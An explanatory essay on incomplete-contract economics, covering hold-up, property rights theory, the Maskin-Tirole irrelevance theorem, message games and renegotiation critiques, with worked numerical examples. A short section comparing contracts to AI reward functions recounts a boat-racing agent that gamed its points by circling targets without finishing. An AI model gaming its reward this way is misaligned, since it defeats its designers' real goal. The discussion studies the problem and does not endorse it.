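# Do Unforeseen Contingencies Make Contracts Incomplete? The Irrelevance Theorem, Its Critics and AI Objectives

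## Contracts, unforeseen events and the hold-up problem

In economics, a contract is incomplete if its terms don't vary with circumstances as fully as the parties would like. Most real contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. The parties presumably did not mean the grower to have to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the buyer to have to pay if the peas arrive rotten, but the terms include neither exception.

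Economists call a full description of how things turn out a *state*, or contingency. It includes which actions are feasible (for example, whether there are any peas to deliver) and what each action is worth to each party. A contract is contingent on the state when its terms differ from one state to another, as when it requires delivery in ordinary weather but cancels it after a hurricane. A complete contract would have the right terms for every state that matters to the parties.

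Since the 1980s, much of the economics of firms has assumed that nobody can write a complete contract, often on the ground that nobody can foresee or describe everything that may happen. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that this ground does not support the assumption. They accept that people cannot describe the future, but claim that people who can forecast what it will be worth to them can often contract just as well without describing it.

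### Why contracts leave things out

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three reasons economists usually give for why contracts are incomplete: some facts are unverifiable, some are indescribable, and some cost too much to write down.

A fact is *observable* if the parties to the contract know it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to the court or arbitrator that enforces the contract. A manufacturer and its supplier may both know how much a new component has added to the manufacturer's profit, but be unable to prove it in court. A clause tying the price to that amount would then be hard to enforce, at least directly.

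A state is *indescribable* if the parties cannot describe it in the contract when they sign, even if they would recognise it later. Tirole (1999) gives his own article, *Incomplete Contracts*, as an example. It began as a lecture, and when he agreed to give it he had no precise definition of what a proper lecture on the topic would be. Research contracts have the same problem more severely, because the purpose of the research is to find out what the innovation will look like.

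The parties may also foresee an event and be able to describe it, but decide that providing for it in the contract would cost more than it is worth. Maskin grants that this reason has force but sets it aside because economists had no widely accepted way to measure the cost of specifying a contingency. Tirole's list of reasons is similar to Maskin's, but it treats the difficulty of verification as a cost of enforcement.

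The dispute depends on the distinction between indescribability and unverifiability, which are easily confused. In the models at issue, a court can usually inspect a good once it exists, even if nobody could have described it in advance, but the court may never be able to check what the good is worth to the buyer. Maskin claims only that indescribability does no harm of its own. Unverifiable facts can still keep the parties from the best outcome.

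### The hold-up problem

Incompleteness matters mainly because it changes what people do before they trade. Suppose a seller can make one unit of a good for a buyer at a production cost of 20. The good will be worth 100 to the buyer, or 150 if the seller first spends 30 on research. Both of them will know whether it is worth 100 or 150, but a court will not be able to tell. The research adds 50 of value and costs 30, so it ought to go ahead.

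Suppose they agree on nothing in advance and bargain over everything once the state is known. Economists call this the *null contract*. Suppose also that bargaining splits the gains from trade (the good's value minus its production cost) equally, as Tirole assumes in a similar example.

| | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 100 | 150 |
| Production cost | 20 | 20 |
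| Gains from trade | 80 | 130 |
| Price after an equal split | 60 | 85 |
| Research cost | 0 | 30 |
| Seller's net payoff | 40 | 35 |
| Buyer's net payoff | 40 | 65 |
| Total welfare | 80 | 100 |

The seller does not invest. She would have to spend the 30 on research before bargaining, and the split would not reimburse her. She would therefore bear the whole cost but receive only 25, half of the return. Without the research, she gets 40 and total welfare is 80, when it could have been 100. The buyer loses too, because he gets 40 instead of 65. Under equal splitting, she would do the research only if it cost less than 25, although it is worth doing at any cost below 50.

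In the *hold-up problem*, a party invests too little because it expects to lose part of the return in later bargaining. Hart (2017) illustrates this in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, with a power plant that might locate next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities and the parties cannot say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, it turns out to be ash. The contract permits high-ash coal, which is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. Because the plant has no other supplier nearby, the mine can charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal. The plant's owner can foresee being overcharged in this way without knowing that ash will be the cause, so he may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport for as long as the plant runs.

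If the seller and the buyer could describe the improved good when they sign, they could set a price of 100 for a good with the listed features and a large fine for failing to deliver it. The seller would net 50 after her production and research costs and the buyer would net 50, so both would do better than the 40 each gets without a contract. If they cannot describe it, the same price fails, because she can deliver the plain good, skip the research and keep 80, while he pays 100 for something worth 100. The contract cannot order her to do the research either, because models of this kind assume that a court cannot verify the investment, and Hart notes that the theory needs some such assumption. For example, a court could check where the plant stands, but perhaps not whether its boiler suits this particular mine's coal.

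### Why economists wanted contracts to be incomplete

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began working on the subject in the summer of 1983, when they were asking why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Aghion and Holden, 2011) describes their 1986 paper as an answer to what a firm is and what determines its boundaries. If a contract has gaps, someone must have the right to decide what happens in them. Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right and identified it with ownership, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover.

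In the coal example, the plant's owner can buy the mine, and can then order low-ash coal and no longer needs to fear building next door. But the mine's manager, now an employee, needs permission to carry out her ideas for running the mine better, and her new boss can demand part of the gain, so she has less reason to come up with such ideas. Which firm should own what depends on whose investment matters more.

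Ownership affects the bargain by changing what each side could do if talks broke down. If the numerical example included a second buyer who would pay 80 for the plain good and 110 for the improved one, a seller who owned her design could threaten to sell to that buyer instead. Without research, this fallback would be worth 60 to her, and an equal split of the remaining surplus would bring her total to 70. With research, the fallback would be worth 90 and the split would bring her total to 110, or 80 after paying for the research, so she would invest. If the first buyer owned the design, she could not take it elsewhere. She would again get 40 without research and 35 with it, after paying for the research, provided he still needed her to produce the good.

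Hart developed the theory further with John Moore in 1990. It is usually called the Grossman-Hart-Moore property rights theory and has been applied in corporate finance, public economics, political economy and international trade (Halonen-Akatwijuka 2016). The theory depends on contracts being incomplete, because a complete contract would leave the owner no decisions to make, and ownership would make no difference. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny apply this reasoning to prisons. They argue against private maximum-security prisons because government contracts, however detailed on food and health care, leave too much open on the guards' use of force and the quality of staff. If a contract could cover those matters too, it would make no difference whether a prison was public or private.

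### Games written into a contract

The theory is therefore challenged by any contract that works despite its gaps. Hart himself describes a simple one, which gives one party the sole right to make an offer and imposes a heavy penalty for any counteroffer. A seller with that right would charge just under 150 for the improved good and keep nearly all of the 100 in total welfare, compared with 80 without research. So she would invest, and she could compensate the buyer with a payment at signing. But the buyer would have no reason to invest, because the seller would take that return too. In Maskin's version, both sides invest. The seller's research raises the good's value, and the buyer develops an input that lowers the seller's production cost. A contract that rewards both investments has to depend on value and cost, but a court can't verify either.

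The contract can therefore specify a *message game*, or mechanism, in which the parties' announcements and challenges determine trade and payments. The court only has to enforce those outcomes, so it need not know what the good is worth. A very simple game, adapted from one of Tirole's, works for the example in which only the seller invests. The seller presents a design, and the buyer either accepts it at a price of 110, in which case she produces the good, or refuses, in which case there is no trade. He accepts a good worth 150 and refuses one worth 100. The seller nets 60 if she has done the research and nothing if she has not, so she does it, even though the contract does not describe the good.

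Economists predict play in such a game by looking for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which every player's choice is best at every stage, including stages that are never reached. The buyer might threaten beforehand to refuse even the improved good unless the price comes down. But once the good is offered, accepting gives him 40 and refusing gives him nothing, so the seller can ignore the threat.

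The arrangement fails if the parties can *renegotiate*, meaning replace the contract's outcome with another that both prefer at that moment. If the buyer refuses the improved good, gains of 130 are lost, so both parties would rather set the contract aside and bargain. An equal split of those gains puts the price at 85 and leaves the buyer 65. Knowing this, he refuses to pay 110, and the seller is back to getting 35 if she invests and 40 if she does not. Under this contract he will never pay more than 85 for the improved good, whatever price they originally wrote in. The arrangement depended entirely on the ban on further dealing, and the two sides disagree about, among other things, whether a court would uphold such a ban.

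### The question in dispute

Maskin and Tirole argue that, under stated conditions, the inability to describe future events does not by itself lower the welfare that a contract can reach. Economists call this result the irrelevance theorem. Hart and Moore (1999), who acknowledge that the theory of incomplete contracts had been "under attack for its lack of rigorous foundations" almost from the start, reply with a model in which contracts are incomplete. Ilya Segal reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In their models, there are very many possible states and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, which together can make the best available contract no better than none. Other critics doubt that parties can forecast as well as the theorem requires. Parties may be unaware of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely, or may find that thinking ahead takes too much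 effort, an idea that Tirole himself took up in 2009. Philippe Aghion and colleagues objected in 2012 that message games can fail when the parties' shared knowledge is slightly less than perfect. Hart now thinks the parties are not fully rational, and his evidence is that he knows of no real contract that uses a mechanism like Maskin and Tirole's.

Much of the dispute is about what the phrase "observable but not verifiable" may assume. Tirole points out that incomplete-contract theorists use it to mean more than it formally implies. Formally, it means that the parties know something the court does not. In practice, theorists also take it to rule out any procedure that would get the parties to reveal what they know, though whether such procedures exist is still unsettled. Maskin admits, however, that his own argument relies very heavily on people's ability to foresee their payoffs, and that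 this may be too much to expect.

### The parallel with AI objectives

A *reward function* is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. A *reward model* is a reward function learned from people's judgements, usually their choices between pairs of outputs.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designing a reward function is much like drafting a contract. The designer and the drafter must both decide in advance how to treat conduct in circumstances they have not thought of. When OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game, it used the game's points as the reward, and the system learned to score highly by circling a cluster of targets without ever finishing the race. The points were a fair measure of good racing in the situations the designers had in mind. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) observes that closing every such gap would require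 a reward defined correctly for every pair of input and output, which is not possible in practice.

The reasons for gaps in contracts and in AI objectives are fairly similar. Designers fail to think of everything, economise on engineering effort, and cannot yet turn some of what they want into a workable reward. A reward model spares them from writing the rule by hand, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it approximates people's preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes. The hold-up problem carries over to AI less readily than the problem of unforeseen situations, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not picture a machine haggling with its designer over its reward as a seller haggles over a price.

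## The case that unnamed contingencies do not matter

In the hold-up example, the seller turns down the research because it would leave her with 35 instead of 40. To compare those figures, she must be able to forecast values, costs and the outcome of bargaining for an improved good that nobody has seen and she cannot yet describe. Maskin and Tirole find this combination of predictable payoffs and indescribable goods throughout the literature on incomplete contracts, and they build their argument on it.

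The seller's calculation is a simple example of *dynamic programming*, in which she works out what will happen at the last stage in each possible case, then reasons backwards to the best choice now. Parties in these models use it to decide how much to invest and who should own which asset. The same models explain the lack of a better contract by *transaction costs*, meaning the costs of foreseeing events, writing them down and enforcing the terms. Maskin and Tirole argue that these assumptions are in tension, because parties in the standard models who are rational enough to compute the return on an investment are also rational enough to write a contract that gets around the missing descriptions. Tirole adds that for rational parties, contingencies are never unforeseen, only "at worst" indescribable. A seller with no idea what might happen could not work out that the buyer was going to hold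 her up.

### Contracting on payoffs

Maskin and Tirole propose writing the contract in terms of what the parties already know. At signing, the parties agree what each should get under each possible pattern of payoffs. They fill in the physical details once they have seen how things turned out.

Maskin and Tirole compare this to a result Kenneth Arrow published in 1953. In principle, an economy could have a market today for every good in every future event, such as one for umbrellas if it rains next June and another for umbrellas if it doesn't. Arrow showed that people can manage without most of these markets if they buy securities that pay money in particular events, wait to see what happens, and then buy goods in ordinary markets. The securities correspond to the contract on payoffs, and the later purchases correspond to filling in the details. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that the analogy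 is rough. An Arrow security pays out when a named event occurs, and everyone can see whether it has. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the parties cannot name the event, and the court cannot see the payoffs.

Their model has three dates. The parties sign a contract, then make investments that no court can verify, and then learn the state and carry out an action. If they could describe the states, a complete contract would be a rule that assigns an action to each one. Since they cannot, they number the actions. A *number-based payoff function* gives what "action 1", "action 2" and so on would be worth to a party, together with any payment, without identifying the actions. In the running example, suppose research lets the seller make either version of the good. The parties can foresee that, with research, action 1 will be worth 100 to the buyer and action 2 will be worth 150, and that each will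 cost the seller 20. Without research, only action 1 (and, as always, no trade) will be available.

The *deciphering key* matches the numbers to physical actions. For example, it may match action 2 to a particular set of drawings. Both parties learn the key only after signing, once the state is known. A *number-based contract* is a rule that assigns an action number and payments to each pattern of payoffs. It might require action 2 at a price of 90 if the payoffs are those just listed.

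The parties also need to agree on how likely each pattern is and how their investments affect its likelihood. Maskin and Tirole grant that shared beliefs are a strong assumption, but point out that both sides of the dispute normally make it. (Tirole has doubts about how people could form such beliefs about things they cannot picture.)

Enforcement is then difficult because the court can verify neither the payoffs nor the key. It can, however, verify after the fact whether a given action is feasible. A contract can therefore require the parties to carry out whatever action the seller proposes, but it cannot require them to produce the higher-quality good, because nobody could say at signing what would make a good better. The contract thus has to include a message game that gets the parties to report what they know.

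### A game that makes lying expensive

Maskin gives a short version of such a game, described here with the numbers of the running example. Once the good exists, the seller announces her production cost and the buyer announces what the good is worth to him. Each may challenge the other's announcement. If neither does, the seller delivers one unit at a price equal to the announced value plus the announced cost, minus 80. A party who is challenged pays a fine of 100.

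Suppose that the seller has done the research, so the good is worth 150, and that the buyer announces that it is worth 100. If the seller accepted this, the price would be 40 instead of 90, and the buyer would gain 110 instead of 60. She challenges him instead. He pays her the fine of 100 at once, and she offers him a choice between one unit at 125 and no trade.

A buyer who valued the good at 100 would choose no trade, because buying at 125 would lose him 25. This buyer gains 25 by buying and has paid the fine either way, so he buys, which shows that he lied. After the fine of 100, he has lost 75, whereas the truth would have earned him 60. The seller receives 225 and spends 20 on production, so she has 205 before her research costs, compared with 20 if she had not challenged him. The buyer can therefore be sure that she will challenge a lie, so he tells the truth.

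She can catch any understatement by naming a price between the announced value and the true one. If he has told the truth, no such price exists, so he picks whichever option a buyer with his announced value would pick, and the challenge fails. She keeps the 100 he paid but must pay a fine of 200. With a false challenge, she could at most sell him the good for just under 150, which would leave her about 30 after production and fines. She gets 70 by accepting his truthful announcement.

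This last step works only if the buyer can always choose no trade at a price of zero. In Maskin's game, the seller may make any two offers, as long as a truthful buyer would prefer the first. This rule seems too loose, because the seller could ask 1,000 in one offer and 1,001 in the other and profit from a failed challenge. Some limit on the offers solves this problem.

The 200 has to go to a third party. If the buyer received it, a buyer who had lied would choose no trade to make the challenge fail and would come out 100 ahead.

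The seller's announcement works in the same way. She would like to exaggerate her cost, since the price rises with the cost she announces. If she announced 60 when the truth was 20, the buyer could collect 100 from her and offer her a choice between producing at a price of 40 and no trade. She would accept the price of 40, which would reveal that her cost is lower than she announced, because a seller with a cost of 60 would refuse to produce at that price.

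Since both parties will tell the truth, the seller can work out in advance what the research will bring her.

| | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value | 100 | 150 |
| Announced cost | 20 | 20 |
| Price | 40 | 90 |
| Seller's net payoff | 20 | 40 |
| Buyer's net payoff | 60 | 60 |
| Total welfare | 80 | 100 |

The seller now invests, because the price rises by the full 50 that the research adds, rather than by 25 as under the null contract. The constant of 80 affects only how the parties divide the total. At 80, the seller gets the same 40 she would have had with no contract, and the buyer gets all of the gain. At 70, each would net 50.

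The same formula gives the buyer a reason to invest. Suppose he could reduce the seller's production cost from 20 to 10 by spending 6 on a better input. The price would fall by 10, from 90 to 80, so he would gain 4. If they split the gains from trade equally instead, the price would fall by only 5, and he would not invest.

### The general version

The 1999 paper has a longer game for when there may be many possible goods and nobody knows at signing what they are. It assumes that each party's payoff is the action's value to that party plus money, that payments can be any size, and that the parties can always fall back on an action they can describe, such as no trade. It also assumes that the contract aims at a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning one where neither party could do better without the other doing worse.

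One party, here the seller, lists the feasible actions, states both parties' number-based payoffs, and gives the key that matches the numbers to the actions. (If she announces nothing, there is no trade and she pays the buyer a large fine, P.) If the buyer does not object, the parties apply the number-based contract to her figures and carry out the action it selects. If he objects, she pays him P, and what happens next depends on what he disputes.

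- If he disputes the list of actions, he either produces a feasible action that she left out or shows that an action on her list is infeasible. The court can check this for itself. There is no trade, and he keeps P.
- If he disputes her own payoffs, he gives her a choice that she would make differently if her figures were true. Suppose that she has put the cost of action 2 at 60 when it is really 20. He can ask her either to carry out action 2 for no payment or to pay 40 and not trade. At a cost of 60 she would rather pay the 40, but at a cost of 20 she would rather produce. If her choice fits her figures, the challenge fails and he pays 2P to a third party.
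- If he disputes what she has said about his payoffs, he announces his own figures and hands P to a third party, so he doesn't profit from the dispute itself. She can accept his figures, and the parties then apply the contract to them. Otherwise she can counter-challenge. He then pays her P, and she tests his figures with the same kind of choice, with the roles reversed.

If P is large enough, the seller will not misstate the actions or her own payoffs, because the buyer would gain by catching her. If she misstates his payoffs to his disadvantage, he can correct them, so he gets at least what he is due under the contract. Because the contracted outcome is Pareto-optimal, she then cannot get more than she is due. In equilibrium, nobody challenges or pays a fine.

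The threat of fines has to be credible, though, and renegotiation can undermine it. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) places both this game and Maskin's in a class that goes back to a 1988 paper by Moore and Repullo. Games in this class are vulnerable to renegotiation because they penalise both parties at once in some cases that never arise in equilibrium. The results below assume that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole have further theorems for when the parties cannot, which rely partly on risk aversion.

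### The irrelevance theorem

The general theorem drops two of the simplifying assumptions, that payments are unlimited and that payoffs add money to the value of the action. Its main condition concerns states across which each party's preferences stay the same.

Maskin and Tirole call two states *equivalent* if, after renumbering the actions, each party has the same preferences in both, including preferences between gambles. Formally, it must be possible to pair each action x in one state with an action x′ in the other so that, for each party i,

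uᵢ(x, yᵢ) = aᵢ · uᵢ′(x′, yᵢ) + bᵢ

where uᵢ and uᵢ′ are the party's utilities in the two states, yᵢ is the party's money, aᵢ is a positive number and bᵢ is any number. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change any choice that person would make. The parties would therefore play any message game in the same way in both states.

A contract is *welfare-neutral* if it gives the same utilities in any two equivalent states, apart from that rescaling. Without descriptions, the parties can only achieve welfare-neutral outcomes, because no game can separate states in which they would play identically. The states in the running example are not equivalent, because the buyer would pay 125 for a good worth 150 but not for one worth 100, and Maskin's game uses this difference.

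Theorem 1 starts from a complete contract that the parties would have written if they could have described the states. Suppose that this contract is welfare-neutral and Pareto-optimal. Suppose also that there is a describable fallback which is always feasible and which both parties like less than the contract's outcome, and that neither the fallback nor the contract calls for payments at the very limit of what the parties can pay. Then there is a message game in which every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the parties the utilities of the complete contract, even though they cannot describe the states. (If some payments do sit at the limit, as they might when a contract punishes someone as heavily as the law allows, the game can still come as close as the parties like.)

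The proof extends the games already described. After the state is known, one party lists the feasible actions and proposes a further game for choosing among them. The other can challenge the list, or can show that the proposed game has an equilibrium with the wrong payoffs. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger picks whatever outcome he likes. If it fails, both parties get a slightly worse version of the fallback. Once the list is accurate, the remaining problem is one that economists had already solved for actions known in advance. If two states are not equivalent, at least one party ranks some pair of options differently in them, such as trading one unit at 125 and not trading. That party's choice between the options shows which of the two states has occurred.

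*Iterated Revelation* (2023) claims that the argument depends critically on transferable utility (in effect, the parties' ability to pass payoffs to each other by paying money) and on dynamic programming, and proposes a procedure that needs neither. The claim about transferable utility fits the game with large fines better than it fits Theorem 1. Theorem 1 requires payments in money, or in some other good that each party always wants more of, but does not require utility to rise in proportion to them. Theorem 1 does need dynamic programming, as Maskin and Tirole themselves stress.

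Theorem 2 concerns when the parties lose nothing from welfare-neutrality. They might want a contract to treat equivalent states differently, either to insure each other or to reward effort. Maskin and Tirole rule out each reason with a condition.

To rule out insurance, they require that the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities of money be the same in equivalent states (that is, a₁ equals a₂ in the formula above). Each party's need for money relative to the other's is then the same in both states, so the parties gain nothing by shifting money from one state to the other. To rule out rewards for effort, they require that effort be *unidentified*. Once someone knows that one of two equivalent states has occurred, learning which one must tell them nothing more about how much the parties invested.

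When both conditions hold, every complete contract has a welfare-neutral substitute that gives both parties the same expected utility at every level of investment. For example, suppose a contract requires the buyer to pay 10 in one state and 30 in an equivalent, equally likely state, and that money is worth the same to him in both. Under the substitute, a fair coin toss decides whether he pays 10 or 30 in either state, so his expected utility is unchanged. Since investment does not change the relative odds of the two states, the seller's incentive to invest is also unchanged.

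Maskin and Tirole say that virtually all the models they know of in the incomplete-contract literature meet these conditions. If so, some assumption other than indescribability must make the contracts in those models incomplete.

### Where a missing description does cost something

Outside those models, the conditions can fail, and Maskin and Tirole call welfare-neutrality "by no means innocuous". In their best example, a worker makes a widget for an employer. The widget may be of high or low quality, and high quality is more likely if he works hard. Hard work also always produces a blue widget and shirking always produces a red one, so the colour reveals his effort. Neither party cares about the colour itself.

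If the parties could foresee the colours, the contract would pay the worker for a blue widget and nothing for a red one. He would work hard, and his pay would not depend on chance differences in quality. Otherwise, they must tie his pay to quality, which exposes him to risk. If he is risk-averse, he then costs more to employ.

Maskin and Tirole give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the worker's utility from pay is its square root, hard work lowers his utility by 3, and his alternative job would give him a utility of 7. Hard work raises the chance of high quality from 50% to 80%. With a colour clause, the employer can pay him a flat 100 for a blue widget, which gives him 10 − 3 = 7. Without one, he will work hard only if the utility of his pay is at least 10 higher for a good widget than for a bad one, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. The cheapest way to do this is to pay 144 for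 high quality and 4 for low. He is no better off than before, but his expected pay is 116, so leaving out the colour clause costs the employer 16. This assumes that the court can verify quality. If it can't, the contract also has to cancel some trades when quality is low, to make the worker's pay depend on quality.

The parties cannot report the colour afterwards, even though they and the court can all see it, because the contract could not name a colour in advance and nobody's preferences depend on the colour once the widget exists. So for any given quality, the parties would play a message game in the same way with a red widget as with a blue one. Quality is different because it affects what the employer would pay to have the widget.

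Another of their examples makes the constraint easier to see. At the end of the job, the parties must choose action A or action B. What A and B physically are depends on whether the worker has worked or shirked. The worker's figures include his cost of effort.

| | Employer's payoff from A | Employer's payoff from B | Worker's payoff from A | Worker's payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After work | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
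| After shirking | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If the worker and employer could describe the actions, they would agree on B after work and A after shirking. The worker would get 4 for working and 2 for shirking, so he would work. But both parties prefer B to A, each by the same margin whether the worker works or shirks. Without a description of the actions, a contract that leads to B after work must also lead to B after shirking. The worker then gets 5 for shirking, so he shirks, and the employer gets 2 instead of 5.

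Insurance fails for a similar reason. Suppose that one of two parties, with even odds, will lose a sum and the other will gain it. They can then take one of two actions, which either cancels both shocks or doubles them. They would like to agree in advance always to cancel. If they cannot describe the actions, the contract can let one party choose, or toss a coin over who chooses. The loser would cancel the shocks but the winner would double them, so the insurance works only half the time. The contract also cannot give the choice to the loser, because in this example a party's wealth does not affect its willingness to take risks, and so no game can reveal who has lost.

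In each of these cases, the useful fact no longer affects anyone's preferences over what is still to be decided. Tirole gives the more familiar example of an employee's past services to a firm that don't affect either side's future gains. Both sides may remember the services, but no message game can reliably get them to report the services truthfully, so the contract can reward them only if the enforcer can verify them directly. The same is true of the standard economic model of an employer and a worker, in which the employer's profit is evidence of the worker's effort but arrives when there is nothing left to choose.

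Tirole treats indescribability as a loss of information. Parties who cannot write "blue" into the contract are no worse off than parties who can write both colours but don't know which one goes with hard work. Economists have long had tools for measuring the effect of such a loss, and Tirole concludes that indescribable events do not call for a new kind of theory. He adds that the two conditions in Theorem 2 are stronger than necessary. For example, if the court could not tell red from blue, the colour clause would be useless, and the parties would lose nothing by being unable to write it.

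These examples limit the theorem more than they help its opponents, because the models that Maskin and Tirole criticised did not rely on coloured widgets or uninsurable shocks. An economist could build a theory of incomplete contracts on such features, but it would be a different theory, and the economist would have to specify which revealing details the parties fail to foresee.

### When one party knows more than the other

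The argument so far has assumed that the parties have the same information, both when they sign and when they trade. Maskin and Tirole conjectured in a footnote that indescribability would still not matter if each party had private information by the time they traded. This turned out to be right, provided that the parties are equally well informed when they sign.

Kunimoto (2008), in *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage*, used the same framework but gave the parties private information at both signing and trading, and found that indescribability can then matter. Private information at trading alone does not make indescribability matter, so the difference must come from adding it at signing. This result does not cover the case in which the parties have private information only at signing.

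This exception may cover many cases in practice. Tirole suggests that people forecast a novel project's returns by analogy with past projects. Two parties will usually have different experience, so he expects them generally to be unequally informed when they sign.

### The charge of unrealism

Hart points out that nobody seems to write contracts like these. The games look far too elaborate for a buyer and a seller to play. In the general version, one party has to list every feasible action and state what each action is worth to both parties.

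Maskin and Tirole deal with part of this objection by adding an opening round. The seller proposes a single action and a price, and the buyer either accepts or pays a small fee to a third party and plays the full game. In the running example, the seller presents the improved good and asks for 90. The buyer knows that the full game would also end with him paying 90, so he accepts. With a fee of 1, she could ask for at most 91. In equilibrium the parties describe one action and trade, and an observer would see something like an ordinary sale.

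They have another version for cases where nobody could list all the feasible actions, even afterwards. The seller states the payoffs but describes only the one action she proposes. For a small fee, the buyer can ask her which physical action a number stands for, or which number stands for an action he has thought of, and can then challenge her answer. This version needs a stronger form of welfare-neutrality, under which the contract must give the same utilities in any two states that offer the same set of possible utilities, even if the states are not equivalent.

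The elaborate game is still needed, since the buyer accepts only because of what would happen if he refused. Maskin and Tirole reply that the theory of such games is meant to find out which outcomes rational parties could reach by contract, not to show that anyone does or should use its general mechanisms. Those mechanisms are complicated, they say, partly because they must work in very general environments. If the answer looks absurd, they think economists should blame the assumption of full rationality and look for a weaker one. Tirole similarly suggests that the theorem may be more a challenge to modelling than a description of how people behave.

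This reply seems right as a criticism of the models. An economist who assumes that parties can calculate every payoff, and then rules out message games because real people would not use them, treats the same people as fully rational in one part of the model and not in another. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that descriptions are unimportant in real contracts. Someone who thinks real parties forecast badly can accept every step of the proof and still reject that claim.

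Maskin is less willing to concede that the games have nothing to do with practice. He notes that auctions and options often work on much the same logic, since people reveal how much they value something when they bid for it or choose whether to buy it. Tirole adds financial markets. If these arrangements do worse than Maskin's game, someone should be able to make money by selling better ones, and Maskin calls it an important unsolved question why nobody has done so. Limited rationality is the obvious place to look for an answer, but in 1999 Maskin and Tirole thought that economists had mostly made little progress in modelling it.

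## The case that complexity and renegotiation make contracts useless

The games described so far depend on penalties that both parties would rather renegotiate away. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal 1999) and *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (Hart and Moore 1999) assume that the parties can always do so. Both papers conclude that when the parties might end up wanting any one of a very large number of goods, the best contract is hardly better than no contract.

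### What renegotiation leaves of a contract

Suppose that research in the running example makes the good cheaper to produce instead of more valuable. The good is worth 150 to the buyer and costs the seller 70 to make, or 20 if she first spends 30 on research. The gains from trade are still 80 without research and 130 with it, so under the null contract she still gets 40 if she does nothing and 35 if she invests. If the parties could name the good in a contract and fix its price, she would keep the whole saving of 50, so she would invest.

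Now suppose that the contract orders the wrong good. The parties notice this before production starts, switch to the right good and split the benefit of switching equally. They always end up trading the right good, so the contract affects only how they divide the gains. If it orders a good worth v to the buyer, with production cost c, at price p, and the total gains from the right good are G, then

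buyer's payoff = G/2 + (v + c)/2 − p

seller's payoff = G/2 − (v + c)/2 + p

The buyer therefore wants the contract to order a good with a high v + c, even one that is extremely expensive to produce, because the seller will pay him to give it up. The seller wants a good with a low v + c. We can call (v + c)/2 the good's *leverage*, since it measures how much the order strengthens the buyer's bargaining position.

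In Segal's model, only one of n possible goods, the *regular* good, will turn out to be worth trading. A *gold-plated* good costs far more to make than the buyer would pay, and a *cheap imitation* costs little but is worth little. The figures and small contracts below are illustrative.

| Good | Value to the buyer | Production cost | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, without research | 150 | 70 | 110 |
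| Regular, with research | 150 | 20 | 85 |
| Gold-plated | 170 | 270 | 220 |
| Cheap imitation | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Research lowers the regular good's leverage by 25. If the contract always required the regular good, the seller would gain this 25 plus the 25 she gets as her half of the larger gains from trade. The contract helps only to the extent that its outcome follows the regular good's leverage.

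If the contract lets the buyer name the good, he names a gold-plated one that costs 270 to produce. Even at a price of 170, which is all the good is worth to him, the seller would lose 100, so she pays him to release her from producing it. If the contract lets her choose, she names a cheap imitation, and he has to pay extra for the good he needs. Research doesn't change how much either party can extract by naming these goods, so in both cases it brings her only the 25 she would have had without a contract.

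### A contract that works for two goods

With only two goods, the parties can get around this problem. Suppose that one good will be regular and the other will be either gold-plated or a cheap imitation, and that nobody knows at signing which will be which. The contract lets the seller either choose the good herself at a price of 100 or let the buyer choose at a price of 200. These are her payoffs before paying for research, including what she gets from any renegotiation:

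| The other good | Who chooses | Good named | Seller's payoff without research | Seller's payoff with research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-plated | Seller | Regular | 30 | 80 |
| Gold-plated | Buyer | Gold-plated | 20 | 45 |
| Cheap imitation | Seller | Cheap imitation | 120 | 145 |
| Cheap imitation | Buyer | Regular | 130 | 180 |

If the other good is gold-plated, the seller does better by choosing the good herself. If it is a cheap imitation, she does better by taking the higher price and letting the buyer choose. Either way, one of them chooses the regular good and research raises her payoff by the full 50, so she invests. The parties can divide the benefit through a payment at signing. The contract does not describe either good, and it leaves them nothing to renegotiate.

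### Why more goods defeat the contract

With more goods, the contract has to cope with many possible mixes of gold-plated goods and cheap imitations. The parties know the mix once the state occurs but the court does not, so the contract must say what happens if they disagree about it. Some of these disagreements are critical, because no outcome can deter both parties from lying. Take two states with three goods, where the figures are the goods' leverage:

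| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State X, without research | Gold-plated, 220 | Regular, 110 | Cheap imitation, 20 |
| State Y, with research | Gold-plated, 220 | Gold-plated, 220 | Regular, 85 |

Suppose the contract is meant to give the buyer exactly the regular good's leverage, less a fixed price. His payoff should then be 25 higher in X than in Y. But every good has at least as much leverage in Y as in X. So if the buyer claims X and the seller claims Y, any order that gives the buyer what he is due in X would give him at least that much in Y, and he would claim X when the truth was Y. A less generous order would let the seller cheat him in X by claiming Y.

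The parties can avoid this only if the contract leaves the buyer at least as well off in Y as in X. Since he loses 25 in leverage by doing research, his other terms have to improve by at least 25 with each additional gold-plated good. The two-good contract meets this requirement, because he pays 100 less when the other good is gold-plated.

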